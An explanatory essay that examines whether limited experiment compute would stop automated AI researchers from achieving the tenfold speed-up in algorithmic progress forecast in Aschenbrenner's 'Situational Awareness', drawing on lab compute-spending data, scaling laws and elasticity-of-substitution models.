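# Experiment compute as a limit on the intelligence explosion in "Situational Awareness"

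## The tenfold claim and what experiments cost

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. One of its best-known recent statements is "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at any intellectual task), which he launched alongside the 165-page text.

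In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner expects that by about 2027 or 2028 AI systems will do the whole job of an AI researcher, repeatedly reading the literature, thinking of ideas, writing the code to test them, and interpreting the results. A leading lab employs a few hundred people at that job. He estimates that the chips available by then for running AI models could run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, and soon at ten or a hundred times human speed. The estimate uses rough inputs, including a guess that a person thinks at 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, and he does not rely on its exact size. He concludes that this workforce would make a decade of progress in AI software in a year or less.

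### Five orders of magnitude in a year

AI forecasters count growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and five OOMs are a factor of 100,000. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

Physical compute, the amount of calculation that chips perform, and software efficiency both grow by such factors. Algorithmic progress means software improvements that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If a new training method needs a tenth of the compute that the old one needed for an equally good model, that is one OOM of algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the OOMs of the two add. Aschenbrenner puts each trend at about 0.5 OOMs a year, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's (2024) abstract for a talk he gave there, so effective compute grows by about one OOM a year.

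The tenfold claim concerns only the software half. At 0.5 OOMs a year, ten years of algorithmic progress add up to 5 OOMs. If automated researchers work through the same improvements ten times faster, those 5 OOMs take one year. Software would then gain an OOM about every ten weeks instead of every two years. A training run that needs 100,000 chips at the start of the year would need only one chip, for the same number of days, by the end. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares this gain to the jump from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023), which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student.

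"Situational Awareness" estimates that going from a few hundred researchers to 100 million, each faster than a person, would multiply research effort by about a million. It claims only a tenfold gain in speed from this, so it already discounts most of the extra effort. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and adding researchers doesn't add compute. The essay calls this probably the most important bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the existing compute.

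The claim also depends on full automation, because people who still do part of the work slow down the rest. Aschenbrenner's estimates account for this. He puts the speed-up at 1.5 to 2 times with AI engineers that have blind spots, 3 times or more once AI does over 90 per cent of a researcher's job, and 10 times or more only when nothing remains for people to do. Whether and when AI will reach that last stage is a separate dispute. What follows assumes that AI systems can do the entire job and exist in very large numbers, which leaves the question of whether they would have enough compute.

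### How an AI experiment works

Most experiments in AI research test whether a change to the current way of building models makes them better, such as a different network design, a new mix of training data or another way of adjusting the model as it learns. A researcher trains one small model with the change and another without it, the baseline, using the same amount of compute for each. The researcher then usually compares the two models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

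A win on a small model is worth little by itself, because the company wants to know about a model thousands of times larger. Researchers bridge the gap with a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's loss to the compute that went into it. They train a series of models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to sizes they have not tried. A common form is

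L(C) = L₀ + k · C^(−a)

where C is compute, L the loss, L₀ a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and k and a are constants that the researchers estimate from their runs. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, the part of the loss above the floor falls along a straight line.

The formula converts an improvement in loss into a saving in compute. Suppose the exponent a is 0.05 and a change lowers k, and so the loss above the floor, by 1 per cent. The old recipe would then need (1/0.99)^(1/0.05), or about 1.22, times the compute to match the new one. About six independent improvements of that size make up a normal year's 0.5 OOMs, and the tenfold claim requires nearly sixty. Researchers also have to measure carefully, because a badly tuned baseline can easily produce a difference of 1 per cent where no real improvement exists.

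If a change alters the exponent a instead, the two lines have different slopes and may cross, in which case the recipe that does better on small models does worse on large ones. The fit can also be wrong. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used a model named Chinchilla to correct a mistake in OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, and Aschenbrenner lists this correction among the decade's biggest breakthroughs. Labs therefore repeat promising tests at larger and larger sizes before relying on them for a full training run.

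Most of the compute goes to repeating experiments at larger scales. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 ideas, each with a ten-thousandth of the compute of its largest training run. Together, these tests use a tenth of that run's compute. The lab then tests the best 100 ideas with a thousandth of the run's compute each, and the best ten with a hundredth each. Each of these rounds also uses a tenth, so the ten trials in the last round, called near-frontier experiments, use as much compute as the thousand in the first. Real programmes are less regular, but Aschenbrenner also says that much of the compute goes to larger-scale checks before the final run, where a lab wants confidence in marginal gains.

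### Three uses of compute

An AI company divides its chips, owned or rented, among three main uses. The first is experiments and related work, such as generating synthetic data (training text that other models write) and training models that the company never releases. The second is final training runs, which produce the models that customers use. The third is inference, which means running a trained model, whether to answer customers or to do research.

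This last use matters for the tenfold claim because automated researchers are trained models and run on inference compute. A chip cannot run a researcher and its experiment at the same time. Situational Awareness assumes a fleet large enough for both and reserves some chips for experiments and training. With a fixed experiment budget, this reserved part does not grow, however many researchers run on the rest.

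In practice these categories overlap. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task, counts as training but consists largely of inference. When an engineer at an AI company asks the company's model to debug an experiment, that is also inference, but the company may record the cost under research.

### How companies divide their compute

Two accounts of OpenAI's spending in 2024 seem to contradict each other. According to the technology news site The Information, OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute, which makes experiments look like the smaller expense. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this ratio to four AI labs in every year they studied between 2014 and 2024, because labs rarely disclose their research compute. They call research compute the coarsest of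 their variables.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, used press reports of the same year's spending and reached nearly the opposite result. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The 1:3 ratio very probably comes from the research and training figures. But the $1 billion was an amortised figure, because OpenAI had spread the cost of its research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024.

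The larger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows where its accounts draw the line between training and research, and a trial run of a large model could count as either. Epoch therefore combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) and separately estimated that the final training runs of the released models cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total. That leaves about nine dollars of other R&D compute for each dollar of final training, whereas the press ratio, taken at face value, gives 33 cents.

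Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even with all three at the top of their ranges, the run costs about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The spending totals are less certain, because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection.

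The discrepancy is awkward for Whitfill and Wu, who estimated research compute as one third of the training compute in Epoch's database of released models, which covers final runs. For OpenAI in 2024, that probably understates research compute by a factor of more than 20, at least in dollars. A constant error would cancel out in their statistics, but they warn that one that changed from year to year would not.

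Wu later helped to test whether OpenAI was an exception. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company had released. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 per cent of its final-run compute belongs to one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu can only place between $5 million and $51 million. They also point out that chips used for experiments sit idle more often, between runs or after a crash, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending.

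Newer figures show how much compute goes to R&D as a whole, but no longer separate experiments from final runs.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | R&D share of all compute spending | Final runs as share of R&D | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about 74% | 9.6% | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | – | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
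| Z.ai, July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | – | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projection) | roughly half | unknown | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | at least 51% | unknown | see below |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at least 66% | unknown | see below |

The even split at OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It is consistent with the dollar figures, since $9 billion is a little over half of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified to a compute budget of $50 billion for 2026, but no breakdown of it has appeared.

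Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved the other way. It filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the filing to break down its compute costs. Of the $8.95 billion total in the first half of 2026, serving customers cost $2.38 billion and free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. The rest, at least $5.93 billion, paid for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That is more in six months than the $4.1 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in all of 2025, a figure Epoch AI takes from The Information. Some of that $5.93 billion or more already pays for AI systems that help with research, but the filing does not specify how much went to experiments.

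The evidence that experiments use more compute than final training runs comes from three companies and ends in 2025. It is fairly strong for that period, since the finding for OpenAI holds even with large errors in the estimates. But the compute left after subtracting final runs is only an upper limit on experiment compute, because it also includes synthetic data generation and other work.

No lab's experiment budget is fixed today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity for all uses roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. But a fourfold increase is 0.6 OOMs, and the tenfold claim involves about 5 OOMs in a single year. Hardware growth at the recent pace would supply only a small part of that, so assuming a fixed budget distorts the question less than it might seem to.

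OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs. The trend yields 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress a year, so each OOM cost roughly $9 billion, ignoring what the company learned from work done elsewhere. Getting five OOMs from the same budget would leave $900 million for each.

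## The objection: experiments set the pace of research

To meet the tenfold claim on a fixed budget, automated researchers would have to learn ten times as much from every dollar of compute. People who doubt that they could keep this up point out that machine learning is an empirical subject. Theory rarely predicts whether a change to a model will help, or by how much, so researchers have to train a model to find out. *State of play of AI progress*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives an example from his team's work on a language model called Tülu 3. A small set of synthetic data for teaching the model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning, which Lambert calls a lucky find. He writes that much of the field's progress comes from exploring data, developing intuitions and gambling on training runs. Automated researchers could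 think of such experiments much faster than people do, but a lab with a fixed number of chips could not run them any faster.

The lab could waste less by catching bugs before a run starts and dropping experiments whose results it could predict. But it can remove each kind of waste only once. After that, progress slows again, because the easy improvements come first and later ones take more experiments to find. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, presents this sceptical argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) in order to answer it.

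Suppose that automated researchers manage this at first, so that the first OOM takes about ten weeks, but that each further OOM takes three times as many experiments as the one before. The second OOM then takes seven months and the third almost two years, so the first year ends with a little over two OOMs instead of five. The factor of three is invented, and the example leaves out the possibility that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. But it shows how a tenfold saving at the start can produce much less than a tenfold gain over the year.

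There is little evidence on the real factor. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* compares AI with other kinds of software and finds that AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress. Each grows about three- to fourfold a year. If all of that extra compute was necessary to keep progress steady, each OOM takes about ten times as many experiments as the last, and the second OOM in the example would take two years. But research teams also grew over the same period, and fast progress attracts money for chips, so the two trends could match for other reasons. Epoch concludes that experiments matter, but does not establish how far researchers could have replaced them.

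Lambert also suggests that if a little more research compute could produce very rapid progress, companies would give it priority over serving customers, so a fall in the share of compute going to research would support his view. The evidence so far is mixed, since the R&D share fell at OpenAI in 2025 but has probably risen at Anthropic since then.

### Bradbury's argument about academics

No lab has tested what a million extra researchers could do without extra chips, but universities already employ many researchers who have few chips. James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, uses them to argue that compute limits progress, and Aschenbrenner calls this perhaps the most compelling form of the objection he has heard. The academic machine learning community numbers at least in the tens of thousands, while perhaps a thousand people in total work on algorithmic progress inside the leading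 labs. If more research effort speeds up progress so much, academics should contribute more to frontier models than they do. Bradbury's explanation is that they don't have enough compute.

Situational Awareness offers several other explanations, one of which is that there are fewer good academics than it seems. Aschenbrenner counts only those at top universities and puts their number in the thousands, which is probably not much more than the labs employ. This only partly resolves the puzzle, because even an equal number of researchers should produce a roughly equal share of the progress.

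Another explanation is that most academics worked on the wrong things. Until shortly before the essay appeared, the great majority did not study large language models. This could explain much of the gap, but the choice of topic may itself depend on compute, because a university group that can't afford to train a large model has good reason to study something else.

Aschenbrenner's point about company know-how is stronger. Labs have learned many details about training frontier models that they haven't published. Outsiders don't know which problems matter in that work, and they often test their ideas against badly tuned baselines. Automated researchers would work inside the lab and have all of this knowledge from the first day. Tuning a baseline properly also takes compute, so this explanation partly overlaps with Bradbury's, but more chips alone would not give outsiders the labs' knowledge.

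He adds that academics can't work at ten or a hundred times human speed, read every paper ever written or copy themselves. He is right, but he assumes that these abilities can make up for a lack of experiments, which is the point in dispute.

The comparison with academics is also imperfect, but the differences don't clearly favour either side. If OpenAI's 2024 budget for R&D compute other than final training runs were split among 100 million automated researchers, each would have $45 a year. At the rental prices that Epoch AI assumed, that buys 15 to 30 hours on a single H100 chip. The same budget split among a few hundred human researchers would give each around $10 million. Each automated researcher would therefore have far less compute than most academics. But they would all work for one company, which could put the whole budget into the most promising tests in a way that thousands of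 separate university groups cannot.

Aschenbrenner offers Google DeepMind as a counterexample. It was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI, yet it did not seem to be making much faster algorithmic progress. The rumour is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. But Google also runs its other products on its chips and rents some of them out, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that the compute a developer uses differs from the compute it owns. Outsiders also cannot measure a lab's algorithmic progress well, because labs keep most of it secret.

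Even if the rumour was right, the example supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than it appears to. When researchers and compute limit each other, a lab with twice the compute but no more good researchers will not progress twice as fast. DeepMind's record would then show that extra compute achieves little without extra researchers, but the tenfold claim depends on extra researchers achieving a lot without extra compute.

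Bradbury's argument is therefore weak evidence for a hard limit. Academics lack compute and know-how, and until recently they also lacked interest in the right problems. No one has separated the effects of these three factors. Still, the argument does put the burden of proof on those who expect large numbers of researchers to be enough.

### The speed ceiling

Aschenbrenner agrees that research effort and experiment compute are complementary, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. He calls the strength of the bottleneck a quantitative question. Economists usually measure it with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which describes how readily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, either input can largely stand in for the other. Whitfill and Wu point out that the objection depends on σ being below 1, in which case each input limits what the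 other can achieve.

A common formula for output from two inputs keeps σ constant at every mix of the two:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Economists normally use it for factories or whole economies, where K is capital and L is labour. For AI research, Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or automated. Today's level of each is 1. The compute weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour.

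Now keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a growing number raised to a negative power shrinks. The labour term (1−α)L^ρ therefore falls towards zero. The compute term stays at α, because 1 raised to any power is 1. What remains is

Y = α^(1/ρ)

This is the speed ceiling, the fastest possible progress when labour is unlimited and experiment compute is fixed. With α = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so even infinitely many perfect researchers would only double the pace. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

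The table applies the formula with α = 0.5. Its entries are multiples of today's pace.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | about 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

σ makes fairly little difference to the speed-up from the first tenfold increase in labour, but it almost entirely determines the speed-up from the millionfold increase that Aschenbrenner expects. With that much labour, research speeds up tenfold only if σ is at least 0.77.

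The result also depends on α, which Forethought sets at 0.5 throughout and treats as less important. At σ = 0.7, an α of 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5 to nearly 17, and an α of 0.7 lowers it to 2.3. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, α is roughly the share that goes to compute, so a lab that spends more on chips than on researchers would have a ceiling below the one in the table.

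### A figure from manufacturing

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps speeding up AI progress without more hardware. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used one for capital and labour in US manufacturing. Epoch wrote that at σ = 0.7, such an explosion would fizzle out "after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

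The 0.7 comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, a working paper by the economists Oberfield and Raval (2014). In manufacturing, σ measures how much companies change their mix of capital and labour when the relative prices of the two change. If σ is 0.7 and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, manufacturers end up using about 7 per cent more capital per worker. Oberfield and Raval estimated σ from census data on factories, using differences in wages between places. Individual plants had a σ of about 0.3 to 0.5. The figure for the whole sector is higher because a rise in wages also moves business from plants that rely on labour to plants that rely on machines.

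Epoch's choice was generous to the other side in one respect, because the published version of Oberfield and Raval (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the sector, which would allow a ceiling as low as 2. But Oberfield and Raval also list other economists' estimates for manufacturing that reach 0.78 and 0.80, which would put the ceiling at about 12 or 16. Some cross-country studies find values above 1, which would mean there is no ceiling. So even for manufacturing, some estimates allow a tenfold speed-up and others rule it out, and whether AI research resembles manufacturing is a separate question.

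Forethought says it doesn't know how Epoch got from 0.7 to "less than an order of magnitude", and the step is not obvious. A limit on how fast software improves also doesn't limit how much it can improve in total. At five times today's pace, software would still gain 2.5 OOMs in a year if improvements got no harder to find.

In an earlier model in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, research effort is the only input and AI systems supply all of it, so better software means more research effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to effort exceed 1, meaning that each doubling of effort more than doubles software efficiency. Epoch considered this about as likely as not. The condition is much harder to meet if research also needs compute for experiments. With α = 0.5 and σ = 0.7, 1 per cent more labour at first produces 0.5 per cent more research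 output. Once software efficiency and the automated workforce have both grown tenfold, the gain falls to 0.27 per cent. Progress would keep accelerating after that only if the returns to effort were almost 4.

If this is what Epoch had in mind, "fizzle" means that progress continues but stops speeding up. That is a serious problem for a self-sustaining explosion, but a lesser one for Aschenbrenner. He relies mainly on the one-time jump in research effort, which he expects to yield several OOMs even if the chain reaction does not sustain itself. The ceiling matters more for his claim, and a ceiling of 5 allows only half the speed he needs.

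Epoch also supports its choice of a σ below 1 by observing that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research in many fields without dramatically accelerating it. This shows that the remaining human tasks hold research back, which Aschenbrenner accepts. But it is little help in predicting what happens when AI systems do every task and only experiments are scarce, and Epoch acknowledges that the evidence is indirect.

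Epoch calls all of this evidence low-quality and does not rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research. It treats a software-only explosion as unlikely by default, which seems a fair use of such evidence. The formula quantifies a vague worry, but its result is only as reliable as the value used for σ. Forethought gives reasons to distrust a value taken from manufacturing, and Whitfill and Wu have tried to estimate σ from AI companies instead.

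### The time that training takes

Large training runs also take months, however much a company spends. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a frontier run takes about three months and that a lab's frontier models come out one to two years apart. At that pace, a lab trains five to ten generations of models in ten years, whereas a single year has room for four consecutive three-month runs.

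This limits automated researchers in particular, because they are trained models themselves. The lab has to train a new model before a better training method can give it more intelligent researchers. Other improvements, such as better tools, better prompts and more efficient inference, don't require a new model.

Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expected them to reach around nine months in about 2027 and then stop getting longer.

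Aschenbrenner has two answers. A lab could do only one or a few big runs during the year, each with several OOMs of improvements found at small scale. Or it could use one of the five OOMs to save time, so that the same chips finish a 90-day run in nine days, and use the other four to improve the model. He finds the first option rather frightening because capabilities would rise in a few large jumps instead of many small steps.

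Epoch's nine-month limit supports the idea of shorter runs. If a lab has to finish a model by a certain date, a longer run performs more calculations but has to start earlier, with worse methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of T years yields effective compute in proportion to T · e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch estimates that each year software efficiency triples and hardware gives 1.35 times as much compute for the money, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. With five OOMs of software progress a year and no better hardware, g is about 11.5 and the best length is one month, so a lab progressing that fast would want short runs anyway.

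Retraining would still take time. In one of Forethought's simple models, software starts out improving about ten times as fast as today, and without retraining, capabilities go to infinity in five months (in reality they would reach some other limit first). If each new generation needs retraining, this takes 16 months when the first run lasts 100 days and ten months when it lasts 30. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. A delay of five to eleven months matters for a claim about "a year or less", but it would not prevent an explosion.

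A difficulty remains, because more efficient training is not necessarily faster. Training proceeds in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A method that reduces the number of steps shortens the run, but one that reduces the computation in each step may let the run use fewer chips while taking nearly as long.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this the serial depth of experiments. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the last. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, objects that the usual growth models have no such limit. In those models, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In his own model, the useful amount of research is the smaller of the researchers and compute available and the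 amount that existing tools can divide up, run at once and put back together.

Better tools raise that limit, and Trammell expects a large one-time jump when AI systems replace people, since copies of a model can share code and results without a training period. He does not conclude that the limit will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion, because hardly anyone has studied how fast it rises. To find out, he suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task for the same length of time, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and seeing at what size extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work.

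## The 2024 reply: ten times more from the same compute

Aschenbrenner concedes most of this objection. In Situational Awareness, he allows that automated researchers might be left waiting for their jobs to finish. He claims only that these researchers would get at least ten times as much out of each unit of experiment compute, and he does not expect an overnight intelligence explosion.

He words the claim in two ways that are not equivalent. He writes in one place that automated researchers would use compute ten times more effectively, which concerns the average unit, and in another that they would raise its marginal product tenfold, which concerns what one more unit would add. If research labour and compute limit each other, the marginal product rises faster than the pace of research, because an extra chip is especially useful to a lab with too many researchers and too few chips. In the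 formula for research output, with compute fixed, a speed-up of Y raises the marginal product of compute by a factor of Y^(1/σ). A tenfold rise in the marginal product therefore goes with a speed-up of only 10^σ, which is 5 when σ is 0.7 and 3.2 when σ is 0.5, so under this condition only the wording about the average implies a tenfold speed-up.

Aschenbrenner expects the gain to come from smaller experiments, fewer wasted runs, better intuition about what will work, and efficiency gains that free compute for more experiments.

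### Smaller experiments

Researchers already test most ideas on small models and extrapolate. Aschenbrenner's example is the Transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. Its inventors trained the original on eight chips for a few days. The example shows that a small experiment can reveal a major improvement. But it leaves out the failed attempts that came before the successful run, and in 2017 eight chips made up a much larger share of a leading lab's training runs than they do now.

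He also thinks that a lab in a hurry could stop verifying marginal gains at large scale and look only for big ones. This would save a lot of compute, because big effects take fewer runs to detect. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so confirming an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many runs. But the lab would have to find enough big effects. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says the Chinchilla correction saved a little over threefold, or half an OOM. Five OOMs in a year would take about ten discoveries of that size.

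Some large gains need no big training run. Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" for changes that remove an obvious limitation from a trained model, such as letting it reason step by step or use software tools. He estimates that step-by-step reasoning can be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on mathematical problems. In OpenAI's InstructGPT research, people rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as a model more than 100 times its size without that training. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that better training and tools after the main run raised GPT-4's success on a set of longer tasks from 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent.

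These gains are large, but Aschenbrenner counts them separately from the trend of 0.5 OOMs a year because he finds them hard to measure on the same scale. A year of unhobbling that needs little compute could make models far more useful and still add much less than five OOMs of training efficiency. He blurs the distinction when he suggests that an intelligence explosion might start with a new reinforcement learning method that yields "a couple OOMs".

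### The 100,000 runs

Aschenbrenner writes that automated researchers could train 100,000 GPT-4-level models in a year to try out new designs. This rests on his forecast that the effective compute of the largest training runs would grow about 100,000-fold (5 OOMs) between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a cluster with that much more effective compute could train an equally good model in a little over a minute, or about 400,000 of them in a year. Training 100,000 would therefore leave most of the cluster free for other work.

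The 5 OOMs come from both chips and software. Aschenbrenner considers 2 OOMs from chips very likely and 3 plausible, and his best guess for software is about 2. His total of 5 therefore requires either 3 OOMs from chips or faster software progress than he expects. With 2 OOMs from each, the cluster could train 40,000 models a year.

"GPT-4-level" also describes the model's quality, not the experiment's size. After 2 OOMs of software progress, a model as good as GPT-4 takes a hundredth of the compute used for the original. That is roughly what the much weaker GPT-3 took in 2020, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Aschenbrenner cites. So he is describing 100,000 experiments that each use about as much compute as GPT-3 did.

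The growth in chips has so far stayed close to Aschenbrenner's schedule. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* of Situational Awareness, he puts GPT-4's cluster at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips and expects the largest clusters to reach about 1 million in 2026 and 10 million in 2028. In Epoch AI's data, the largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. By March 2026 the largest had 690,000, at a site in New Carlisle that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. That site has 69 times the capacity of GPT-4's cluster, a difference of 1.8 OOMs. The figure covers the whole site, so it is an upper limit on what a single training run there could use.

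Outsiders know much less about software progress since GPT-4. If it continued at 0.5 OOMs a year after GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, it added another 1.8 OOMs by March 2026. The table shows how much the number of runs depends on this assumption. Each row assumes that a lab uses the whole cluster only for these runs.

| Case | Chips, as a multiple of GPT-4's cluster | Software efficiency, as a multiple of GPT-4's | GPT-4-level models a year |
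|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 forecast, plausible growth in chips | 1,000 | 100 | 400,000 |
| 2027 forecast, very likely growth in chips | 100 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Largest site in March 2026, software on trend | 69 | 63 | about 17,000 |
| Largest site in March 2026, GPT-4's original methods | 69 | 1 | about 280 |

If the largest site keeps growing as fast as it did between September 2024 and March 2026, and software stays on trend, the total will pass 5 OOMs during 2027, which would prove the forecast right. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

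Even so, the figure supports the argument less than it appears to. At any date, a cluster can run 100,000 experiments that each use a hundred-thousandth of the compute in a three-month training run. GPT-4's own cluster could have run that many in 2022. The experiments grow in absolute size over time, but so do the largest training runs. If an idea that works at GPT-4's level usually works in any larger model, 100,000 tests at that level would be very valuable. If the gap in size between the tests and the largest models matters more, automated researchers in 2027 would be no better off than people were in 2022.

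Small experiments are easy to automate. The researcher Andrej Karpathy set an AI agent to work on a small language model, and in two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). For Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, a crux is whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

### Fewer wasted runs and better guesses

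Aschenbrenner asked colleagues at AI labs how much compute a team could save by avoiding careless bugs, getting experiments right the first time and running only the informative ones. They agreed that most projects could fairly easily cut their compute use by a factor of 3 to 10. He imagines 1,000 automated researchers each spending a month's work checking the code for one experiment before it starts. A workforce of 100 million could check 100,000 experiments this way at once, and at a hundred times human speed the month's work would take about seven hours.

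The colleagues knew how their own labs worked, so their estimate is some evidence. But Aschenbrenner doesn't say who they were or how many there were, and the range is wide enough to affect the conclusion. A tenfold saving would establish the tenfold claim by itself, at least at the start, while a threefold saving would leave another factor of 3.3 to find.

Better intuition could make some experiments unnecessary. Aschenbrenner tells of an intern at a leading lab who kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher who said there was no need because the result was predictable. The senior researcher had learned what tends to work from years of trying things out. Automated researchers could learn from every experiment in the lab's history, and the lab could train them on millions of results. They might also learn to predict the outcome of a large run after its first 1 per cent. Suppose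 nine runs in ten fail and researchers now let all of them finish. Stopping the failures after 1 per cent would reduce the compute used by ten runs from 10 units to 1.09, about a ninefold saving. The real gain would be smaller, since people already stop runs that are obviously going wrong.

"Situational Awareness" quotes Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, on "yolo runs", his name for experiments in which a researcher sets dozens of details by intuition and gets them right on the first try. Wei called people who can do this "surely 10-100x AI researchers". He was informally judging their ability and did not measure how much compute they save.

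Wei's later writing partly supports Aschenbrenner's use of it. *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* mentions a researcher who was better at yolo runs because they had built the codebase. Every copy of an automated researcher could know the code that well. But Wei also spent a month testing the effect of each decision he had made by intuition while working on OpenAI's deep research tool, and he writes that he learned unique lessons from it. In that case, intuition only postponed the experiments. He adds that an AI researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed with one seminal work every few years. A reputation for intuition may therefore depend a good deal on which projects people remember, even though the lab also has to fund the failures.

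Aschenbrenner also writes that some researchers produce ten times as much progress as others with the same compute. Automated researchers with that talent would speed up a lab less if it already gave its best people most of the chips. If half of a lab's compute goes to researchers who get ten times as much out of it as their colleagues, bringing everyone up to their level would speed up the lab by a factor of only 1.8. For a tenfold speedup, automated researchers would have to be much better than the best people, which Aschenbrenner expects.

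### How the savings combine

A simple formula helps to show which of these gains multiply:

progress per unit of compute = u · v / c

Here u is the share of runs that work as intended, v is the average amount learned from a working run, and c is the compute the run uses. Removing bugs raises u, better choices raise v, and smaller experiments lower c. If u doubles, v increases by a factor of 2.5 and c halves, the combined gain is tenfold. The best argument for Aschenbrenner's number is that several improvements, each seemingly moderate, would be enough to reach it.

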